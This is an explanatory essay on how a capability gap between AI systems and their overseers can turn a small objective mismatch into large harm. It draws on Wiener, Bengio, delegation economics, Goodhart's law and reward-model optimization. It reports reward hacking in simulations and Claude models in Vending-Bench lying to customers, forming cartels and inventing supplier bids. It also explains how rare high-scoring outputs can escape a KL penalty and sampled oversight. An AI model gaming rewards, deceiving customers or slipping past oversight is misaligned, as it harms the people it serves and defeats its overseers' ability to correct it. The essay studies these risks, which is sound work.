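# Capability gaps between AI systems and their human overseers as a source of misalignment risk

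## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Designers seldom manage to give an AI system exactly the objective they have in mind. One of the oldest arguments in AI safety is that a small error of this kind does little damage in a weak system, because the system can't do much with it and its supervisors can see and repair what goes wrong. The same error could do a great deal of damage in a system far more capable than its supervisors.

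A traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates the pattern. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, to train neural networks to control cars joining a highway from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled the other cars. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, which seems like nearly the same goal. Small networks merged and slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks, given the same reward, stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because vehicles on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging traffic. The average commute grew considerably longer because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

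The reward was identical for the small and large networks. Past a certain size, the networks abruptly switched from merging to blocking, and the true result dropped sharply. However, Pan and colleagues planted the flaw on purpose, and nobody was inspecting the ramp. A traffic engineer who inspected it would probably have found the problem within minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed flaw can become harmful as a system grows more capable, but it doesn't test whether supervisors would miss the flaw.

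### The terms

Misalignment is a difference between the objective an AI system actually pursues and the one its designers intended. Training can leave a system with an objective that nobody wrote down. In the traffic case, the misalignment clearly comes from the proxy objective, a measurable target that designers use because what they really want is often hard to measure. A video site, for example, may care about its users' well-being but can more easily count how long they watch.

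Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of flawed proxy reward. A proxy may include all the right aims but weigh them badly, as when a traffic controller gets too small a penalty for acceleration and so burns too much fuel. It may substitute one quantity for another, such as speed for commuting time. Or it may cover too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and congestion moves to the side streets. In most of their experiments the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who compared the two on ordinary behavior would have found little wrong with the proxy.

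Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for actions that score well on its objective. The traffic study varied it mainly through the size of the network, and as a check also through the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. (That a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

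The overseer is the person, group or weaker AI system that judges, corrects or stops a system's work, and the capability gap is how much more capable the system is than its overseer. Unlike optimization pressure, which describes a system working on a task, the gap depends on who the overseer is. The same coding program may be slightly more capable than the senior engineer who reviews its output and far more capable than the customer who runs it. The gap can also widen without any change in the system if the overseer has less time or more to check.

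Capability gaps come in three kinds, which the literature often conflates. In a gap of knowledge and judgment, the overseer cannot tell whether a piece of work is good, however long she studies it. In a gap of speed and volume, she could judge any single item, but the items arrive too quickly or there are too many of them. In a gap of strategy and persuasion, the system is better than she is at planning around obstacles and influencing what people believe, so her own verdict becomes suspect because the system's output helped form it. One kind can exist without the others. For example, a pocket calculator is much faster than its user, who can still check any sum it produces.

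### From Wiener to Bengio

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, put the gap in speed between machines and people at the center of the problem. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but worried that they would understand it too late. A machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it went about it, and criticism after that point changes nothing, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can stop. Wiener thought the machine only had to be faster than its operator for this to happen, not more intelligent.

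Wiener added a comparison from neurology. A patient with locomotor ataxia can have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because no signal tells him what position his limbs are in. An operator who has a working off switch but no timely information is in a similar condition. Wiener concluded that if people start a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

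The other two gaps appear more briefly in the same article. Wiener observed that designers who program a machine to improve its own play lose any real understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. He also compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a Roman slaveholder who owned a clever Greek philosopher, and supposed that the slaveholder must often have done what the slave wanted. He offered no evidence for this comparison, but he did have the example of a checkers program developed at IBM, which could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

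That man was Arthur Samuel, and he disagreed. In a September 1960 reply in *Science* (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), he held that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

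Samuel's description of machines may well be right, but it does not answer Wiener, who had opened his article by rejecting that saying. A machine can pursue a mistaken objective without having a will of its own. Stopping the car on the ramp was a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it followed from the reward by a procedure the researchers had supplied, yet none of them wanted it. Samuel's reply is reassuring only if one also predicts that the subsidiary intentions will stay within bounds the programmer would accept.

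Samuel did make the prediction, and it held for a long time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which comments on an earlier, more hopeful paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and credited the computer with a very large contribution to human progress. But he also traced Wiener's calm in 1952 partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited, and noted that this belief had held up poorly. The two men therefore disagreed partly about how wide the capability gap would become. Samuel's prediction held for machines that were mostly far weaker than their operators, which does not settle what happens with machines that are stronger.

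The modern statement of the claim comes from *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio considered the objection that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals might do harm but wouldn't necessarily, and that designers may yet learn to align such systems well. He answered that they have not learned to do so yet, and that "a slight misalignment may be amplified by the power differential" between the AI and humans. Most of the advantages he listed for machines belong to the gap in speed and volume. For example, a program can copy itself onto many computers and pool what the copies learn, and it can read nearly the whole internet.

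In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio gives a reason to expect a capability gap to amplify the danger from differing goals. Differences in goals among people seldom end in disaster, he argues, because most people have comparable intellects and many weak people can combine against a strong one, as they do in a democracy. Without that rough equality, the balance would be lost. He draws a comparison with powerful corporations, which find more loopholes than small ones. This is an argument from analogy, and it assumes that greater capability turns into greater power over events. That doesn't always happen, since a brilliant system without money, network access or authority has little power. A mediocre system can also have a lot of power if it controls an electricity grid.

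Bengio later described the mechanism in more detail in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Developers cannot write a complete specification of everything an AI system must not do, so they write an approximate one, presumably in ordinary language, and then give the system a goal to reach within it. If the goal is easy to reach under every reasonable reading of the specification, no problem arises. If the goal and the specification conflict, Bengio expects the search for a solution to find readings of the specification that satisfy its letter but defeat its purpose, as a good team of lawyers does with a tax code. On this account, amplification requires both a system that is good at searching for solutions and a task on which the intended behavior gets in the way of success.

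### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument from a small misalignment to a disaster needs four premises:

1. Some mismatch between the system's objective and its designers' intention will remain.
2. The more capable the system is, the more the mismatch costs.
3. The overseer fails to notice the mismatch or to correct it.
4. The harm cannot be undone.

Any one of these four premises could be false even if the others are true, and the conclusion needs all four. Only the premise that some mismatch will remain has wide support. Bengio reports that researchers in reinforcement learning, economics and AI safety generally agree that it is very difficult to write an objective that captures what people want. He adds that existing systems already depart from their makers' wishes, for instance in their biases. The mismatch premise would be false if designers could state their intention exactly,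 or if a system could reliably recover it from imperfect instructions.

Whether capability raises the cost of a mismatch is an empirical matter, and the traffic study belongs to a set of experiments with mixed results. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. Five led to a fall in true performance and four did not. In one test with the Atari game Riverraid they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and then judged it by the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew more skillfully, survived longer and scored higher, so the wrong objective did no harm as capability grew. (Some of the networks also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe and perfectly useless.)

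The premise about the overseer covers two separate failures. An overseer may lack information, as Wiener's ataxia patient did despite being able to act, or may be unable to act on the information they have. Bengio lists several obstacles to simply unplugging a dangerous system, which he takes from Oliver Sourbut: the system may gain power quickly or without anyone noticing, software is easy to copy, and people who depend on the system's services may resist a shutdown. However, recognizing a bad result is sometimes far easier than producing a good one. In the blocked ramp example, seeing a stationary car takes no skill in traffic control. Overseers may also have AI systems to help them, although Bengio cautions that those systems would probably have to be safe and aligned themselves.

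A mistake is catastrophic rather than merely expensive when it can't be reversed. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He may go bankrupt, but the loss is limited to him and his creditors. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games whose scoring rules differ from what the country really wants. Such a machine could win according to those rules while the country is destroyed, leaving nobody able to correct them. Bengio makes a related point about law. Legislators close loopholes after companies have found them, and it is not clear that people would get many chances to make such corrections with a system much more intelligent than they are.

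People disagree widely about the last three premises. Bengio describes numerous debates, many of them with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and answers people who expect advanced AI to be kind or who trust companies and existing laws to control it. Much of his answer is that, with stakes this high, anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. This argument supports precaution, but it does not show that the premises are true.

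To put the dispute in numbers, Bengio asks readers to estimate the probability that superhuman AI becomes affordable to a midsize company within ten years (A), that someone then launches a dangerously misaligned system of this kind (C), and that existing defenses would protect humanity (D). If we leave out deliberate misuse, which he also includes, his formula for the risk reduces to P(A) × P(C) × (1 − P(D)), where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. If A and C each have a probability of one half, the risk is 2.5 percent when the defenses have a 90 percent chance of working and 12.5 percent when they have a 50 percent chance. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show how much the risk depends on the overseer and on reversibility, both of which Bengio includes in D.

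The premises are logically separate, but a wide capability gap could make several of them true at once. It may both increase the harm from the mismatch and make the overseer less likely to catch it. Estimating the probability of each premise in isolation and multiplying the estimates will therefore probably understate the risk.

### Misunderstanding and knowing departure

A system can fail to do what its designers intended because it misunderstands the task, or because it represents their intention correctly but pursues something else. Both are misalignment under the definition above and under Bengio's description of the alignment problem as a mismatch between human intentions and the AI's "understanding and behavior". The traffic networks fit neither case well, because they received positions and speeds as input and a number as reward, and had no access to what anyone intended.

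A more capable system should misunderstand people less often, so some people expect alignment to become easier as systems improve. Bengio replies that a system may understand what people want and still not do it. If he is right, misunderstanding is mostly a problem of weak systems, and the claim about strong ones has to rest on cases where they knowingly depart from what people want.

A model that misleads customers because it is confused can look, from the outside, like one that does so deliberately. In a trial with real customers, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Anthropic's Claude promised refunds that it never processed and told customers it would meet them in person in a blue blazer and a red tie. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was tested in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs's simulation of a vending-machine business. Epoch AI's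 *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the current version scores models only on the money in their account after one simulated year. Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, and Inc. reported that it lied to customers about refunds, once offering a customer $3.50 and then reconsidering. Customers would have had much the same experience in both cases, but the earlier model seems to have been confused, while the later one had considered the refund first.

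Later models show no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that it earned less money. The testers found none of the earlier deception. Deception returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

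How much this counts as misalignment depends on what the testers intended. TechRadar reports that the instruction was to maximize the bank balance at the end of the year. A model that read this as permission to bluff, in a game with no real customers, may have understood its task well. Calling the lies a knowing departure from the testers' intent assumes that the testers wanted honest trading without saying so, and that the model recognized this. The bank balance is not evidence for either assumption.

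## When does a small difference in objectives stay small, and when does it grow?

Whether a more capable system turns a small mismatch into a large loss depends on the kind of mismatch in objectives. Two models, simple enough to check with a calculator, lead to opposite conclusions. Both use the economists' terms principal, for the party that delegates a task (here, a designer or overseer), and agent, for the party that carries it out (here, an AI system).

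### A shifted target

Suppose the right action depends on a fact θ that differs from case to case, such as the best dose of a drug for a particular patient. The principal's loss from an action a is the square of the error, (a − θ)². The agent knows θ exactly, but its objective is slightly off, so it always picks a = θ + b. The principal knows θ only roughly, with a variance of σ².

If she delegates, she loses b² every time. If she decides for herself, her best choice is the average value of θ, and her average loss is σ². She should therefore delegate whenever b is smaller than σ. With b = 0.1, she loses 0.01 by delegating whether σ is 1 or 10. If she decides for herself, she loses an average of 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. A tenfold wider gap in knowledge strengthens the case for delegating but doesn't change the loss from the mismatch in objectives.

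A more skilled agent also helps the principal. If the agent aims at θ + b but misses by a random error with variance s², the principal loses b² + s² on average. As the agent's aim improves, the principal's loss falls toward b².

The economist Bengt Holmström set out this problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates his benchmark case, in which θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently, but she can limit which decisions it can make. Her best limit is a ceiling, below which the agent does as it likes. When b = 0.1, the best ceiling is 0.9, which lowers her loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087. If she decided for herself, her loss would be 0.083.

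Later work supports the general pattern. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal does better to delegate than to ask the agent for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably because a principal who knows less will block some good decisions too. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that letting the agent choose freely within an interval is the best policy when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Squared losses make the principal risk-averse, but this probably matters little, since Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion.

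The conclusion depends on the principal knowing roughly how large b is. Suppose she believes that b is 0.1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 10 in the remaining one. Her expected loss from delegating is then about 1.01, nearly all of it from the rare case, so with σ = 1 she should keep control. In Laussel and Long's (2019) model of voters who decide how much freedom to give a politician, greater uncertainty about the state of the world widens the range of policies that voters should leave open, while greater uncertainty about the politician's preferences narrows it. An overseer of a powerful AI system is likely to be uncertain about both.

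A more knowledgeable agent isn't always better for the principal either, even when she knows b. Anesi and Seidmann showed that over a range of intermediate biases she strictly prefers an agent who cannot tell certain states apart. Suppose b = 0.1 again, and the agent knows only which quarter of the range from 0 to 1 contains θ. The principal offers it four decisions, one at the middle of each quarter. The agent would prefer a decision 0.1 above the middle of the quarter containing θ, but the next one up is 0.25 above it, so the agent chooses the middle, as she wants. Her loss is about 0.0052, which is lower than the best she can get from a perfectly informed agent with a ceiling. If she offered the perfectly informed agent the same four decisions, it would move up a step whenever θ was near the top of a quarter.

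Still, the losses in all these variations are small as long as the bias b is known to be small. This assumes that the bias stays the same as the agent grows more capable, and that the agent stops at a target close to the principal's. An agent that wants as much as possible of something has no such stopping point.

### An omitted good

Now suppose the principal cares about two goods, x and y, and her true value is ln x + ln y. Each extra unit of a good is worth less to her than the one before, and her value falls without limit as either good approaches zero. The agent has 10 units of resources to divide between the two goods, so x + y = 10. Its proxy objective includes only x.

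If the agent starts at x = 2, the true value is 2.77. As the agent shifts resources toward x, the value rises to a maximum of 3.22 at x = 5, then falls to 2.20 at x = 9 and −0.01 at x = 9.9. Each further tenfold cut in y lowers the value by about 2.3, so the loss has no limit. Moving from x = 9.9 to x = 9.99 increases x by less than one percent, but the principal loses more than she did between x = 9 and x = 9.9.

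A principal who watched only the early stages would have been pleased, because the agent keeps making her better off until x = 5. She does not become worse off than she was at the start until x passes 8.

If the proxy instead includes y but gives it a weight of 0.9 rather than 1, the agent maximizes ln x + 0.9 ln y, which it does at x = 5.26 and y = 4.74. The principal loses only about 0.003 relative to the best division. Pursuing this proxy harder makes no difference, because moving away from that division in either direction lowers the proxy's score. For any weight w on y, the loss is ln[(1 + w)² / (4w)].

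| Weight on y in the proxy | Share of resources that y receives | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.24 |
| 0 | approaches none | no limit |

Leaving something out of an objective is the extreme case of giving it the wrong weight. Quite large errors in the weight do modest harm as long as the weight is not close to zero.

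This result holds only if the proxy has diminishing returns to both goods. The proxy x + ln y gives y its full weight but counts every unit of x equally, so the agent stops giving resources to y at y = 1, and the principal loses 1.02. When the reward is linear in both goods, even a small error in a weight can move the agent from one extreme to the other.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem in which a small error in the reward changes what the agent does. The agent receives a large reward M for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives it M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step toward the final one, the agent does best by staying there permanently. For instance, if the round trip to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, the agent earns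 an average of M/1000 per step by doing what the designer wanted, and fifty times as much by staying at the intermediate goal. The error is small relative to M but large relative to the average reward per step, which is the relevant comparison.

### The general theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about omitted goods. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which the principal values, and give the agent a proxy that covers only some of them. Their assumptions are as follows:

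- The principal's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A resource constraint limits the attributes jointly. Once the agent reaches the limit, more of one attribute requires less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes, and never changes.
- The agent eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go, or upward without end if it has no maximum.

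The theorem concerns the feasible states that are worth at least u to the principal, where u is any level of utility, however low. If these states form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded) for every u, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the principal's utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

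The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least u. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. Removing a little of an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy includes gives another feasible state with a higher score. The low floor ensures that there is still some of the omitted attribute to remove. The new state must be worth less than u, because its score is higher than that of any state worth at least u. An agent that keeps raising its score will therefore end up among states worth less than u.

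A small difference in objectives grows mainly because attributes trade off against each other and the omitted ones can fall very low. If an omitted attribute uses none of the resources that the agent wants, the agent has no reason to reduce it. If its floor is high, the damage stops there. Compactness excludes worlds in which the principal would accept the trade forever. For example, if her true value were simply x + y, and y could go below zero like a bank balance, the agent could exchange y for x without end and she would never lose anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, if each has a minimum resource cost per unit, and if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. Diminishing returns of this sort are common, so the condition is less unusual than it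 sounds.

The theorem applies regardless of how many attributes the proxy omits or what method the agent uses. A proxy that covers 999 of the principal's 1,000 concerns meets the theorem's conditions just as well as one that covers a single concern. This is probably the clearest mathematical demonstration that a small difference in objectives can lead to an unlimited loss.

However, the theorem describes only where optimization ends up, not how soon it gets there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a content recommendation site whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement quality, the site's true utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell quickly. The same eventually happened with every other pair. A weak agent, or one interrupted in time, can leave the principal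 better off than before. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limiting optimization to reduce the risk from a flawed objective.

Whether the real world resembles the model is a separate question. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that neither this paper nor several others on Goodhart's law aimed to identify which models would be informative about a version of the law severe enough to cause extinction.

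One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined is to make the agent hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, but they concede that protecting a large set of unlisted attributes is difficult.

The other remedy is to let the principal revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent might destroy a vast amount of y for a tiny gain in x before the principal can respond, and her only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The remedy works better if the agent never wastes resources, so that whatever y loses goes to x. She can then direct the agent to the attributes she currently cares about most, let it take a small step, and choose again. In the example with two goods, she would tell it to raise x from 2 to 5 and then stop.

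This second remedy works only if the agent moves slowly relative to her inspections. An agent that shifts one unit between inspections might overshoot from x = 5 to x = 6, which lowers the value to her by 0.04. An agent that shifts 4.9 units could move from the best possible division to one with a value of −0.01 before she looks again. This example illustrates Wiener's worry about speed. The model also assumes that the principal can see every attribute, including the ones left out of the proxy, and that the agent does not interfere with her attempts to correct it. It therefore includes a gap in speed but not the gaps in knowledge and persuasion.

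### Why good measures go bad

The example with two goods is an instance of Goodhart's law. When x is low, increasing it increases true value, so x looks like a good measure until the agent optimizes past x = 5. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure and a goal can diverge, and capability affects each differently.

The mildest variant is regressional. Suppose a score equals an item's true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Items that score 6 will have an average quality of only 3, because a high score partly reflects luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and notes that ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for the effect. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any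 inexact measure. But in this example selecting harder still improves quality, though by only half as much as the scores suggest, so a principal who allows for the noise will be neither surprised nor harmed.

In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Sometimes the measure was only an approximation, just as a straight line may fit a curve well over the range that engineers observed and fail badly outside it. In other cases the relationship itself changes. For instance, Manheim and Garrabrant note that wind speed relates to height differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that holds near the ground fails higher up. The cars that blocked the highway ramp in the traffic study seem to be another example. Average speed tracked commuting time in ordinary traffic, but not in the traffic that the larger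 networks produced. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because a system's behavior can change sharply as it scales up, often with little warning.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure without teaching the students anything. The link can also break in subtler ways, without cheating. If students do well on two tests partly because they are good at taking tests, a teacher who trains that skill may raise both scores, but the scores will then be less closely related to each other. Similarly, an energy company that builds many windmills where its model predicts strong wind may change the wind enough to make the model wrong.

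Finally, in the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the (possibly invented) story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill them for the reward. Even without a reward, an agent that knows which measure a regulator will use can arrange for the regulator to select cases that also suit the agent. Economists study a related problem in how to pay employees who have several tasks.

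*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant hardly resembles the law Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some force here, because if Goodhart's law includes the mere fact that top scorers are partly lucky, it is always true but seldom alarming. The claim that capability amplifies a mismatch depends on one of the other three variants, in which a system reaches unusual conditions, acts on the things that link the measure to the goal, or anticipates how its overseer will judge it. All three become easier as the system grows more capable.

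### Heavy and light tails

Statisticians can say more precisely when noise is harmless. Let the proxy score U be the sum of the true value V and an error X. Whether a very high U comes mostly from V or from X depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how quickly probability falls as values become more extreme. Human height has a light tail, so nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, while some people are thousands of times richer than average because wealth has a heavy tail.

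In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal is critical to whether the law applies. The law is more likely to apply when the discrepancy has a long tail.

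This matters for a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model makes errors, they also penalize the language model for straying from its original behavior, which they trust more. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. It is zero if the two models behave identically. Training then aims to maximize the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is.

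*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A new model scores above t once in every t attempts and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its average score by at least about t × 1/t = 1, whatever t is, but the divergence depends heavily on t. The table compares this case with a light tail, in which the original probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ.

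| Score threshold t | Divergence with a heavy tail | Divergence with a light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the new model can get the same gain in score with almost no penalty by making its rare high scores rarer and higher. This doesn't work with a light tail, because a score of 10,000 was so improbable to begin with that making it happen once in 10,000 attempts is a drastic change and incurs a large penalty.

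If the error in the score is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, there are models whose average score is as high as one likes, even though their divergence from the original model is close to zero and their true value is about the same. These models behave normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score it doesn't deserve. An overseer who checked a random sample of outputs would rarely see one of these.

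A flawed proxy can be safe to optimize when its error and the true value are both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the two are also independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

Whether the error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only in outputs of middling quality and varies more than quality does. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with large errors, so true value stays in the ordinary range however high the score threshold is. They think that independence fails in practice and that this may explain why other researchers have measured true performance falling as optimization continues, even though reward models seem to have light tails. *The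 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that does not assume independence and adds a benign form of the law to the weak and strong ones.

The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models. Kwa and colleagues used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a model producing it one percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03, a much smaller gain for the divergence than those in the heavy-tailed column of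 the table. However, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, and no search can cover more than a tiny part of them.

The word "catastrophic" in the title of their paper means only that the true value ends up no better than that of the original model, so all the optimization was wasted. That corresponds to the weak form of the law and is much milder than the unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The loss could be far worse if the rare outputs with enormous scores were themselves destructive, but that would be a further assumption.

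### The conditions that decide the matter

The first question is whether an objective omits something or only misweights it, but this may be hard to tell in a weak system. Suppose the agent in the two-goods example lacks the means to reduce y below a certain floor. A more capable agent has more actions available, so its floor is lower. The table gives the principal's loss relative to the best division.

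| Proxy objective | y can fall to 1 | y can fall to 0.1 | y can fall to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + 0.9 ln y | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| x + ln y | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| x only | 1.02 | 3.23 | 5.52 |

In the column for the least capable agent, the second and third proxies both lead the agent to choose x = 9 and y = 1. One agent does so because its objective favors keeping that much y, and the other because it can't get rid of it. A principal who tested both at this stage would have no reason to prefer either. They behave differently only when more actions become available, when she may have less control over them.

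Adding resources has a different effect from lowering the floor. If the total rises from 10 to 100, the loss from the 0.9 weight is still 0.003. Under the proxy x + ln y, the agent keeps y at 1 when the best division would set it to 50, and the loss rises from 1.02 to 3.23. But the principal's true value also rises, from 2.20 to 4.60, so she is better off than before even though she is much further from the best she could have had. People who argue about whether misalignment grows with capability may be talking about either the loss or the true value, and only a fall in true value is harm in the ordinary sense.

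How much harm an omission can do depends on whether the omitted good is a necessity. If the true value were ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), the principal could tolerate having no y at all, and would lose at most 1.19 from total neglect of y, even if the agent had unlimited power. With the original logarithms, the loss has no limit. Omitting something like breathable air from an AI system's objective is therefore far more dangerous than omitting the variety of films on a video site.

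Tails matter most when developers rely on a penalty for unusual behavior to contain the errors they have missed. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in models that score text, but they warn that rewards from other sources may have heavy tails, which are common in the world. Developers can rule out enormous scores by capping the reward, but the cap can itself be a flaw in the objective. Financial returns have heavy tails, so an agent that trades stocks for a capped reward has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses, even though huge losses are what its owner would most want it to avoid.

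## Can an AI system's values be close enough to human values?

In the two-goods calculation, leaving out one good is disastrous, while giving it a somewhat wrong weight usually does little harm. Which error is more likely when the objective has to cover everything people care about? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a pessimistic answer in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that people value many different things, and that some of these matter so much that a future without them would be worth almost nothing, even if it had all the others.

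Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A powerful system with nearly every human value except this one might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever. A system that cared about enjoyable feelings, but not about what the feelings refer to, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. And a system that cared about everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he wasn't sure this is possible.

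In *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of values, losing even one of which would remove most of the future's potential value. He did not claim the same of every human value. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares getting most values right to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

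Yudkowsky argued that intelligent systems would not all come to value novelty just because it is useful, since exploring helps only up to a point. A gambler facing ten slot machines with unknown odds should try them all for a while and then play the best one for the rest of the night. Most systems that maximize a fixed objective would likewise stop exploring, whereas people want some novelty for its own sake. A very intelligent system also would not notice that its objective was worthless and rewrite it, because it would judge the new objective by the one it already had.

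Some of the post's readers were unconvinced. One commenter pointed out that losing a beam does more harm to a tower resting on four beams than to one resting on 25, and that this reflects the importance of each beam more than the fragility of the tower. A fuller version of that objection appeared 13 years later.

### A region of acceptable values

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people's values would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, so "human values" describes a region of possible values rather than a single point. Even one person might arrive at different values depending on accidents of how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fell inside the region, the result would be no worse on average than a future shaped by some other human. You might still consider that future much worse than one shaped by your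 own values, but Grace notes that this problem would not be specific to AI.

This region lies inside a larger one, which also contains the values that incentives can keep in line. Particularly evil people mostly don't do anything very objectionable, because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects the larger region to shrink for more capable creatures but not to vanish. Pessimists therefore need to know how close is close enough, as well as show that perfect alignment is impossible, and Grace thinks nobody knows how close that is.

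This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every difference in values is fatal, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. People have learned to live with one another's values in a world where nobody can get everything they want. Bengio credits rough equality for this, but a wide capability gap would remove that equality, and nobody has observed what happens when one person's values govern everything.

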